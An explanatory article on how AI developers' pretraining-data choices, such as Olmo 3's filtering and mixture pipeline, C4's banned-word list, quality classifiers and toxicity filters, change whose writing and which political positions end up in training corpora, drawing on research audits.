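# How AI developers' choices of pretraining data shape the politics of their models

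## What does a developer decide when it assembles pretraining data?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, called the corpus. People wrote most of these documents for other purposes. They include news stories, forum threads, shop pages and court rulings, and some argue for or against a policy, a party or a government. Developers who choose what goes into the corpus therefore also decide, intentionally or not, how much of each argument the model learns from.

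### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar and facts this way, along with whatever habits of argument are common in its training documents. If most documents containing the words "rent control leads to" go on to mention housing shortages, the model will give "shortages" a high probability after those words.

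A base model is a model that has been through pretraining but no later training (post-training). It continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. It can continue a union leaflet or a chamber of commerce newsletter in the appropriate voice. But across many prompts, some continuations come out more often than others, and researchers study base models because post-training cannot have caused those tendencies.

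Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then on pairs of answers with the better one marked, and often finish by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. This teaches the model to follow instructions, decline some requests and keep a certain tone.

### A pipeline that outsiders can inspect

Few developers publish their pretraining corpus or explain how they assembled it. *OLMo* (2024), the first paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, reported that even developers who release a model often withhold its pretraining data. The best recent exception is a later member of the same family, Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each step in building the model's pretraining corpus, Dolma 3, and Ai2 released the data and code along with the model.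 This is one developer's account of its own work, and Google or OpenAI may do things differently at any step.

For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips, and post-training took about nine days. Developers don't repeat a run that long to test a different blocklist, so they settle most data questions on small test models and trust that the results carry over. Engineers and researchers make these decisions. The Olmo 3 credits list ten people for acquiring pretraining data and fourteen for curation experiments, with five on both lists, and have no category for editorial or political review.

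### Choosing sources and extracting text

The raw material is mostly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 of its snapshots from mid-2013 to December 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Web pages from the archive made up 76% of the pretraining tokens. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6% and computer code 6.9%, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%. The team says it considered sources based on whether they could yield enough tokens to affect what the model can do.

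Common Crawl makes some of the choices before Ai2 handles the data. It collects about three billion pages per crawl, far less than the whole web, so its software ranks addresses by harmonic centrality. This measure adds up 1/d over all other sites, where d is the number of links one must follow to get from one site to the other. A site one link away from ten others and two links away from a hundred more would score 10 + 50 = 60. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* says it prefers this measure to Google's older PageRank because spammers find it harder to inflate with artificial links. That is a sensible engineering reason, but the ranking also puts a local party branch or a small-town paper further back in the queue if few sites link to it.

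Website owners also influence what is collected. They can use a file called robots.txt to list what automated visitors should not collect, and Common Crawl's crawler follows it. Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), states the same policy for Ai2's own data collection and rules out paywalled content.

A web page comes as code that mixes the writing with menus, scripts and advertisements, so the developer must pick a tool to extract the text. These tools can differ in whether they keep, for instance, the comments beneath a news story. Ai2 used a tool called Resiliparse, following DCLM, an earlier open dataset project, and reused DCLM's extracted text where it was available. Developers copy much of their curation from earlier projects in this way, because reusing a method that worked is easier than testing a new one.

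### Rules for language, addresses and words

Next come simple rules that a computer can apply to billions of pages cheaply. Ettinger and colleagues report how much of the starting pool each one removed:

| Rule | What it drops | Share of starting pool removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Pages whose web address contains a banned word or fragment | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 40.4% |
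| Symbols | Documents with too few letters and digits | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat themselves heavily | 12.5% |
| Line rules | Lines of numbers or stock phrases, and documents with little else | 2.8% |
| Language | Documents that do not score as English | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Documents with too few sentences or too many suspect ones | 3.7% |

About 15% of the documents remained after filtering. The team ran the English test late in the sequence because it is slow, and notes that the order of the filters does not change the outcome.

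Keeping only English text is the most obviously political choice, though developers make it for practical reasons, such as the language of their benchmarks. A model trained this way learns about French pension reform from people writing about it in English. A small classifier scores each page, and the team kept pages that scored at least 0.65.

The address blocklist targets spam and pornography, and its banned words come from two earlier open datasets, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. A fragment chosen to catch pornography can also match the address of a sexual-health charity. One of the word rules deletes lines with phrases such as "read more...", and another marks sentences with many capitalised words as suspect. The team removes a document if it has fewer than five sentences or if at least a fifth of them are suspect. It took the sentence rules from an older dataset and kept only the two that improved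 its test results. The minimum length removes more than any other rule, and it affects people who write short posts more than people who write essays.

### Removing duplicates

Much of the text on the web is duplicated, and training on it many times wastes computing power. Ai2 first removed exact copies, which cut the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. It then removed near-copies, such as the same article on several sites with different headers, keeping only the most recently crawled version. This left 9.8 billion documents. Finally, it deleted long passages that recur across documents.

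Removing near-copies matters a good deal for political text. An opinion column that 300 newspapers reprint is 300 documents before this step and perhaps a handful after it, so the developer has in effect decided that wide distribution should not give a column more weight in the training data. Some near-copies remain because the pool was too large to compare all at once. The software split it into 32 parts and searched within each part, so two slightly different versions of the column both stay if they land in different parts.

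### Scoring quality and filtering toxic text

A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles examples the developer chose as good. Ai2's positive examples included several collections of chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Its negative examples were a sample of ordinary web text. A high score therefore means roughly that a page reads like a clear explanation or a helpful chatbot answer. This is a standard of style and doesn't mention politics.

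Developers regard quality filtering as technical because they judge a classifier by the benchmark scores of models trained on the pages it selects. *OLMoE* (2024), on another Ai2 model, says that DCLM's builders refined their dataset through repeated tests aimed at raising scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and on similar benchmarks. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) points out that "quality" then depends on which benchmarks developers pick. A quality filter also changes the mix of subjects, even if no one intends it to. In that paper's test corpus, DCLM's classifier raised the share of pages about politics from 7.9% to 12.4%.

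Developers usually filter out toxic text at about this stage. The original Dolma had a separate content filter between quality scoring and the removal of duplicates, while Olmo 3's web pipeline relies more on its blocklist of web addresses. Developers justify this filtering on grounds of safety, which few people would call partisan, but someone has to define harmful text and find it automatically. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and tested the filtering strategies they found. The strategies reduced harmful content but also left vulnerable groups more underrepresented.

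### Setting mixture weights

After cleaning, the developer decides how much of each source to use. This amount depends little on the source's original size. Olmo 3's final mix includes the mathematical web pages about four and a half times and the code about three times, but it draws only two thirds as many tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks as the pool contains.

Ai2 also set weights for 24 topics within the web text. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, explain the method, which leaves little to taste. The team trains a swarm of tiny models, each on a different random mixture; the rule of thumb for Olmo 3 was five models per category, or about 120 for 24 topics. It tests every one on benchmark tasks and records how badly it predicts the correct answers. For each task it then fits a curve of the form

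error = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a₂₄p₂₄),

where each p is a topic's share of the mixture and each a is an estimate of how that topic raises or lowers the error. Finally a solver finds the shares with the lowest average error, subject to a cap on how often any topic may repeat.

Politics is the largest of the 24 topics in the DCLM web data that Chen and colleagues used, at 611 billion tokens. The 52 tasks they used to set each topic's weight cover mathematics, code and commonsense questions. The formula for the weights has no term for political balance, so politics pages are weighted by what helps with those tasks. For Olmo 3, the solver raised science and software far above their natural shares, which left less room for other topics.

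The share of political text in a data mixture depends on which tasks the developer optimises the mixture for, even when nobody chooses that share. When Wettig and colleagues optimised a mixture for MMLU, politics rose from 7.9% of the corpus to 9.6%. When they optimised for HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it fell to 5.5%.

At this stage Ai2 used the quality score again to rank pages within each topic. It discarded the bottom 40% and allowed up to seven copies of the top 5%. Political pages were therefore ranked against other political pages, and the writing style that the classifier scores highly determines which of them are repeated or left out.

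### A refined dataset near the end, much of it machine-written

Developers now commonly finish pretraining on a smaller and more selective dataset, a stage called midtraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reported large benchmark gains from midtraining the previous generation of Olmo models. Olmo 3's midtraining dataset has 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the size of the main run. Web pages make up a little over a quarter of it, and most of them scored in the top tenth for quality.

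Ai2 typically judged a candidate dataset by briefly training a model on five billion tokens of it mixed with five billion tokens of web text, then comparing the result with a model trained on web text alone. If scores in mathematics, code or question answering rose enough, Ai2 tested the dataset in larger trials. Researchers ran these tests in parallel, each working on a particular skill.

About 58% of the midtraining tokens are synthetic by the labels in Ettinger and colleagues' breakdown, mostly meaning that another model wrote or rewrote them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned discussions from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. The developer decides which model does the writing and what instructions it gets, and the reasons can have little to do with the content. Ai2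 replaced some mathematics text rewritten by Meta's Llama with text from Qwen, because Llama's licence would have required "Llama" in the name of any model trained on Llama's output. That swap has no political meaning in algebra, but when a model rewrites history or current affairs, its own training affects what it keeps and how it phrases it.

### How a neutral filter shifts a political balance

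Any of these steps can have a political effect, even though none has a political purpose. Suppose a collection has 10,000 pages, of which 400 lean left, 200 lean right and the rest lean neither way, and a developer applies a filter that drops short pages. If the right-leaning pages are more often brief forum posts and the left-leaning ones more often long articles, the filter might keep 60% of the left-leaning pages and 45% of the right-leaning ones. That would leave 240 left-leaning pages and 90 right-leaning ones, raising the ratio of left to right from 2.0 to 2.67.

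The general rule is that the new ratio equals the old ratio times the ratio of the two pass rates:

240 / 90 = (400 / 200) × (0.60 / 0.45) = 2.0 × 1.33 = 2.67.

Even a mild filter shifts the balance between two sides if it passes them at different rates, but one that removes 85% of each side leaves the balance unchanged. The effects of successive filters multiply. Four filters that each favour the same side by a factor of only 1.1 would raise the ratio between the sides from 2.0 to 2.93, and an engineer who checked any one of them would see little to worry about. The effects can also cancel out if some filters favour the other side. The same rule applies to repetition, with the average number of copies in place of the pass rate, so a sevenfold weight on favoured pages can shift the balance far more than a blocklist that removes 1% of the pool.

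The rule describes the corpus. How far the model's answers move with it is a question for experiments.

### Four routes into an answer

The politics of a chatbot's answers can come from sources other than pretraining data. In post-training, the model learns from example answers that people write or rate, so if those people prefer a certain framing of abortion or immigration, the model learns to produce it. A developer can also influence answers through the system prompt, a set of written instructions placed before every conversation and usually hidden from the user. The developer can rewrite these instructions in an afternoon without any training. With retrieval, the chatbot looks up web pages while answering, so its reply may follow whatever the search returned that day.

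These routes are hard to tell apart from a finished model's answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in both Dolma 3 and the post-training data they examined for Olmo 3, so either stage could have produced a left-leaning answer. The stages also overlap. About 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining data consists of instruction examples of the kind used in post-training, and the chatbot conversations used to build its quality classifier came from models that had already been through post-training elsewhere.

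A researcher can separate the routes by removing them one at a time, first turning off search, then deleting the system prompt, and finally asking the base model the same questions. Anyone can do all of this with Olmo 3. With a closed commercial chatbot, an outsider can often turn off search and can sometimes replace the system prompt through the API, but seldom gets access to the base model.

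## How do filters for quality and harm change whose writing is kept?

The pass-rate rule applies to groups of writers as well as to political sides. Researchers know most about the filters from 2019 and 2020, because Google and OpenAI described theirs in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild them. Developers mostly use different filters for newer models, but these still include parts of the old ones.

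### Reddit votes as a test of quality

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, so Reddit's users decided which pages counted as worth reading. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites 2016 figures in which 71% of those users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, 43% identified as liberal and 19% identified as conservative.

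The original corpus is not available, so Gururangan and colleagues examined a public replica, OpenWebText. In it, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian ranked highest, with about 1.5% each, followed by the Washington Post and the New York Times. The Daily Mail was the only right-leaning newspaper in the top ten, with half as many documents as the Guardian, and Fox News was not among them.

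It's hard to say how much of this the Reddit votes caused. The BBC and the Guardian publish a lot of free articles, so many other selection rules would also keep much of their writing. A link needed only three upvotes, which it could get even in a small conservative forum. But a page that nobody posted to Reddit was excluded, however good it was.

### A list of banned words

Google built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and trained its T5 model on it. One filter dropped every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's makers wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list has since spread widely, with versions in 28 languages according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*.

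*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without its banned-word filter. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million documents, which is 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a banned word.

They then sorted the documents by dialect, using software that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and on census data for the places the tweets came from.

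| Variety of English, by the software's label | Share the word list removed | Share of the final corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

By the pass-rate rule, the list cut African American English by 38% relative to White-aligned English (0.58 / 0.938 = 0.62). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later made their own count with the same software and found that the list reduced the number of African American English documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

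The software's labels are poor, though. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to check 1,054 of the texts. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of texts that the software had labeled with 50–60% confidence, but in only 23% of those it had labeled with over 90% confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to pages that the software labeled African American English, many of which were probably spam.

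For words that name a group, Dodge and colleagues published relative likelihoods and no removal rates. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a term and a removal coincide with how often they would if the two were unrelated:

PMI = log [ P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal)) ]

Researchers used 22 patterns to test how often Google's blocklist removes pages that mention gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest likelihood of removal, well ahead of racial and ethnic terms. In a random sample of 50 removed documents, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these removals were therefore the kind Google intended, but a large minority were mistakes.

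The mistakes matter for politics because some of the removed pages discussed political subjects. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and only 31% of the documents fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters held medical, religious, legal and political writing. Because the word "sex" is on the list, the filter would remove an article on sex discrimination. The removed pages also included legislative discussions of same-sex marriage. The team recommended that developers stop using word lists to filter web data.

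### The public sees a list of websites

On 19 April 2023 the Washington Post published a ranking of the websites in C4 that readers could search by domain. Storybench, a site about how journalists work, reports that researchers at the Allen Institute extracted all 15.7 million domains for the newspaper. Dodge and colleagues had charted the top 25 sites two years earlier, but the Post's list was the first of its kind to reach the general public. Willison (2023), a programmer, found his own blog in 106,649th place.

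The partisan and state outlets attracted the most attention. Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* highlighted the Russian state broadcaster RT and the hard-right American site Breitbart, both in the top 200, and the white supremacist site Stormfront, which ranked 27,505th.

Ranks like these make the sites seem more important than they were. The New York Times ranked fourth with only 0.06% of all tokens, so neither RT nor Breitbart, which ranked lower, can have supplied more than that. An outlet's presence also doesn't show which of its articles were included or what they argued. The ranking did show that a word list does little to keep out propaganda, which seldom contains swear words. The filter let Stormfront through even though it removed debates on same-sex marriage.

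The Post could rank the websites in C4 only because the dataset was public. According to Gizmodo, C4 made up 15% of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model, while OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data for GPT-4, which it had released the month before.

### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI began using a quality classifier to filter Common Crawl pages. Dodge and colleagues report that the filtered pages made up 60% of the model's training data and that an expanded version of the Reddit-linked corpus made up another 22%. OpenAI also used the Reddit-linked pages as the classifier's examples of good writing, so Reddit upvotes influenced the selection of both sets of pages.

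Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish good examples, a mix of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books, from a random sample of Common Crawl, based only on the words and pairs of words in each text. The classifier gives each page a probability of belonging with the good examples, and it was right 92% of the time on text outside its training data.

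To find out whose writing the filter scored highly, the researchers needed text of known origin. Web pages rarely show where their authors live, so the researchers used school newspapers, which can be traced to a school's address. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools, scored each one with the filter, and matched the schools to census data and election results.

Schools scored higher if they were large, public and urban, and if the adults nearby were well educated and owned expensive homes. Each effect was small. The team's estimates imply a gap of about 12 percentage points between two schools of the same size and type in very different counties. The higher-scoring school is in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The other is in an entirely rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.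 Together, the measured characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

An appendix reports that schools in Republican-voting counties had lower scores. When the team added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote to their model, each ten-point increase in that share was associated with a score 1.1 points lower, and the effects of rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant. Rural areas vote Republican so consistently that the data cannot separate the two explanations. The team left the vote out of their main model because they thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to affect how students write. That is a reasonable judgement rather than a finding, and whatever the cause, a filter that gives rural writing lower scores also gives lower scores to writing from Republican areas.

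An article's topic affected its score far more than where it came from. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. The classifier had learned to recognise news reports and encyclopaedia entries, and the student articles most like these were about national politics and written in the third person.

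The quality filter did not measure whether an article was true. Its scores for 9,900 articles from news outlets that a fact-checking site rates as reliable did not differ significantly from its scores for 7,700 articles from outlets the site rates as unreliable (p = 0.085). With that many articles, any real difference must be small. The filter gave 0.93 out of 1 to an article falsely claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death by having grocery shops ban them, and 0.001 to a school newspaper's feature on graduating seniors.

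### Filters for educational text

Many developers have since changed what their classifiers select for. FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset from Hugging Face, keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational. *GneissWeb* (2025) explains that Meta's Llama 3 rated a sample of pages according to a written instruction, and a smaller classifier was then trained to imitate its ratings. For GPT-2, Reddit's users had judged quality. The FineWeb-Edu classifier keeps 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens with the usual pass mark of 3, and 5.4 trillion with a pass mark of 2.

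*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a paper on building an Arabic model, used FineWeb-Edu's instruction, in English and in Arabic translation, to rate the educational value of Arabic web pages. The resulting classifier scored 0.48 on a 0-to-1 measure of agreement with those ratings, close to the English original's 0.50, so both match their ratings only roughly. The pages it chose still gave better test results than those from a rival filter that kept a quarter more text. That is a good reason to use the classifier, but using it means that a definition of educational value written for English pages can determine which Arabic pages a model learns from.

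Educational filters remove an especially large share of everyday speech. Deas and colleagues looked for African American English in 12 open corpora and found the lowest share in FineWeb-Edu, at 0.0009% of documents, or about one in 113,000. The share was about 0.03% in a sample of FineWeb, the dataset it comes from, so the educational filter seems to have cut it roughly thirtyfold. RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, had the highest share at 0.18%. These counts come from the same unreliable software as before, but labeling errors would have to be very lopsided to produce a gap that wide.

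The same team ran 16 newer language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of texts in African American English and mainstream White English. Thirteen scored the African American English texts lower. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, which doesn't fit the usual complaint that Wikipedia-based filters are to blame.

More text would not necessarily improve representation, either. The native speakers recognised features of the dialect in some C4 texts, but thought 51% of those texts were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of that 51% looked machine-made, and the rest included marketing in which companies imitated the dialect.

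### Seven filters on the same web pages

In March 2026, Stranisci and Hardmeier updated the comparison with a review of 55 technical reports. They found eight kinds of strategy for keeping harmful text out of training data, and found that developers had become less open about them. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 mention no such strategy. Google's report on Gemini says only that the company filters harmful content according to its policies, which is too vague for an outsider to test.

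The researchers could rebuild seven filters: two word lists, three classifiers for toxic language, and two quality classifiers in the GPT-3 style. They ran these on five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. To see whom the filters affected, they looked for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and sorted these people by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

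| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, Wikipedia as model | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
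| Quality, Reddit links as model | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harm systematically make women less visible, and their table shows a clear but modest decline. Women account for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% after C4's word list, the harshest of the five harm filters. The quality classifier modelled on Reddit links raises women's share to 24.7%, a much larger change. Part of the loss under the harm filters comes from their working as intended, since the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

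The study can't show how much harm the filters removed, because its only measure of harm is what the filters flagged, and their results differ. Profanity-check flagged just 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. The word lists also cover different things. The most frequent matches for C4's list were sexual words and "dick", which may sometimes be a first name in sentences about named people. Hatebase's most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", which will catch a lot of history and biography.

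The quality classifiers did worst on this count. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but over 90% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit-based one kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both therefore raised the share of flagged text in the corpus. Some developers rely on quality filters for safety. *Apertus* (2025), on an open model from Switzerland, explains that its developers did not apply their toxicity filter to FineWeb-Edu because that dataset was already strictly selected. An educational filter may well be safer than the two in the benchmark, since it discards over 90% of the web text, but Stranisci and Hardmeier did not test one.

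### The case for filtering, and a complication

Developers have good reason to filter pretraining data, because models trained on raw web text can produce abuse and later training does not fully prevent it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further training on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that they could still produce it in response to a prompt.

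Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this reasoning. They trained small Olmo models, with one billion parameters each, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus a growing amount from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share rose from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

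The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan data in their training rose, but they also became better at recognising toxic text. When the team then applied a technique for suppressing toxicity, the models trained on some 4chan data ended up less toxic than the model trained on none. Beyond a certain share, more 4chan data made the results worse again, and the team doesn't recommend a share as high as 25%.

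Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. For a concept i with direction vᵢ (a vector of length one), Li and colleagues define its entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i.

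To make a model less toxic, researchers push its activations away from the toxicity direction as it writes. If that direction overlaps with another concept's, the push also moves that concept and makes the model worse at things unrelated to abuse. A push of 10 units moves the other concept by 9 if the overlap is 0.9, and by 5 if it is 0.5. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, a feature that was rare in training overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added more examples of it. The same seems to happen with toxicity. Simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly but reliably better from the internal activations of the model trained on the most 4chan text than from those of the model trained on none.

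This is a reason not to remove every offensive page, but the models were tiny by current standards, and the benefit appears only if someone applies the correction. A developer who releases a base model for anyone to download can't count on users to apply it.

The benefit also doesn't extend to everything a developer might want to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that stayed ignorant of the subject even when people tampered with them. It suggests that filtering works better for knowledge, which a model can't easily reinvent, than for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no precise knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing medical text token by token made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. The model could apparently distinguish material it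 had trained on from material it hadn't. Toxicity is different because its vocabulary also appears in harmless text. A political stance seems more like a tendency than a body of knowledge, but none of these experiments tested one.

### Missing voices and political views

Most of this research measures whose writing a filter keeps, or who is mentioned in that writing. A filter can change either of these a lot while barely changing how favourable the corpus is to a particular policy.

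C4's word list reduced the share of documents in African American English from about 0.11% to 0.07%. Even in the unrealistic case where every one of those documents supported some policy and exactly half of all the others did, overall support in the corpus would fall only from 50.055% to 50.035%. That would not noticeably change the balance of argument in the corpus. The loss may still be serious for people who speak the dialect, since Dodge and colleagues expect models trained this way to work badly on their writing.

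The effect could be much larger on a narrow subject. If supporters of same-sex marriage write about their own relationships and opponents write about scripture, a list that bans sexual words might remove far more of the supporters' writing than the opponents'. Nobody has checked, because Dodge and colleagues sorted the removed pages by topic and dialect, not by what they argued. Similarly, the classifier gives lower scores to school newspapers from Republican counties, but much of the students' writing is about subjects like football, so the scores don't show whether the classifier disfavours conservative arguments.

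The C4 audit measured attitudes toward two ethnic groups in the text that the filters kept. Dodge and colleagues gave a model built on T5 294,000 questions that asked it to choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. It chose the answer more flattering to the Jewish person 67% of the time, and the answer more flattering to the Arab person only 37% of the time. In C4 itself, 73% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in C4's New York Times articles and disappeared in those from Al Jazeera, where the words around both groups were mostly negative. So the choice of outlets can affect how favorably a corpus describes people, as well as how often it mentions them. The team cautioned that they had not shown that the text caused the model's answers, and associating an ethnic group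 with bad driving is different from taking a position on immigration or the Middle East.

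## Do models take their political stances from pretraining data?

Ceron and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test whether models learn policy positions from their training data. They estimated the politics of several training datasets, asked the models trained on them about policy, and compared the results. They chose three model families whose pretraining datasets don't overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 (trained on RefinedWeb, a filtered web dataset) and Pythia (a research model trained on The Pile, an older and less curated collection). Olmo 3 is the only one whose data has been published for every stage of training.

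### Counting left and right

Judging a document's politics takes a large language model, which is too slow to run on a whole corpus, so the team worked from random samples. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection without requiring the size of the corpus in advance. In an earlier round on Olmo 2's data, doubling the sample from 100,000 documents to 200,000 changed the left-leaning share only from 4.1% to 4.3%. The team excluded datasets of computer code, so its percentages cover only the remaining data.

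Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each sampled document as left, right or neutral. The team told them to consider vocabulary (such as "death tax" versus "estate tax"), agreement with either American party's positions, and which sides of an issue the document covered. The neutral label includes all documents that aren't about politics. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, the team kept the left or right label. If one chose left and the other chose right, the team used Gemma's label.

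By this count, about 5.4% of pretraining documents lean left or right, compared with about 2.5% of post-training documents. Every dataset has more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, with a left-to-right ratio of 1.77 in Dolma 3 and between 1.66 and 2.55 across the pretraining datasets. The ratio is much higher in Olmo 3's post-training data, at 4.47 in the pairs of better and worse answers and 6.29 in the example conversations.

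The labels contain many errors. On 2,923 American news articles already rated by human experts, Qwen alone identified 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, and Gemma did about the same. If Qwen missed documents in Dolma 3 at those rates, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be about 2.5 instead of 1.77. Qwen also labelled about 10% of the neutral articles as partisan. At that rate, it would label 10% of a corpus with no political content as partisan, but the two models together labelled only 5.4% of Dolma 3 that way. Their false positive rate must therefore be lower on recipes and product pages than on news, but the test doesn't show how much lower, so a good part of the 5.4% could be mistakes.

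The team also checked the imbalance without the labels, by counting documents from 94 well-known American news sites. Of the Dolma 3 documents from these sites, 85% came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence of an imbalance than it looks, because 74 of the 94 sites count as left-leaning. If a corpus had the same number of documents from each site, 79% would come from left-leaning outlets.

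Curation may change the kind of political writing in the data more than the amount. In Olmo 2's data, left-leaning documents came more often from established news outlets and right-leaning ones more often from blogs. The gap was wider in the more selective midtraining data. News outlets among the top 25 web domains supplied 7% of the right-leaning documents in the main corpus but only 1% in the midtraining data, while their share of left-leaning documents rose from 11% to 14%. The remaining right-leaning documents were almost entirely blog posts, along with pages from Conservapedia and a creationist institute. A model trained on this data learns conservative positions from a narrower and more extreme set of writers than it does progressive ones.

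### How closely the models match

For the comparison with models, Ceron and colleagues moved from left and right to eight policy issues. They used a language model to label whether a document supported or opposed each policy. The two models they tried for this job averaged 77% and 78% precision on 200 hand-labelled documents per issue, which means that roughly a quarter of the labels were wrong. One simple measure of a dataset's stance is then

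support share = supporting documents / (supporting + opposing documents),

where 50% means an even split. Their published counts give these shares:

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile | Olmo 2's example conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 79% | 77% | 97% |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 76% | 75% | 97% |
| Larger welfare state | 68% | 68% | 92% |
| Open foreign policy | 61% | 59% | 86% |
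| Restrictive migration policy | 46% | 46% | 16% |
| Law and order | 43% | 42% | 31% |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 29% | 27% | 23% |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 26% | 27% | 29% |

In the web text, opposition to free-market policy outweighs support by nearly three to one, but views on migration are almost evenly divided, so the text is not uniformly left-wing. The example conversations are more one-sided on most issues, although some of those figures are based on few documents (104 for migration).

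The team then gave the models 239 policy statements of the kind voting-advice websites use to match people with parties, and averaged the answers for each issue. The stances of models and datasets correlated at r = 0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, and 0.88 between Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. It was only 0.66 between Pythia and The Pile, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, because Pythia gave so many invalid answers.

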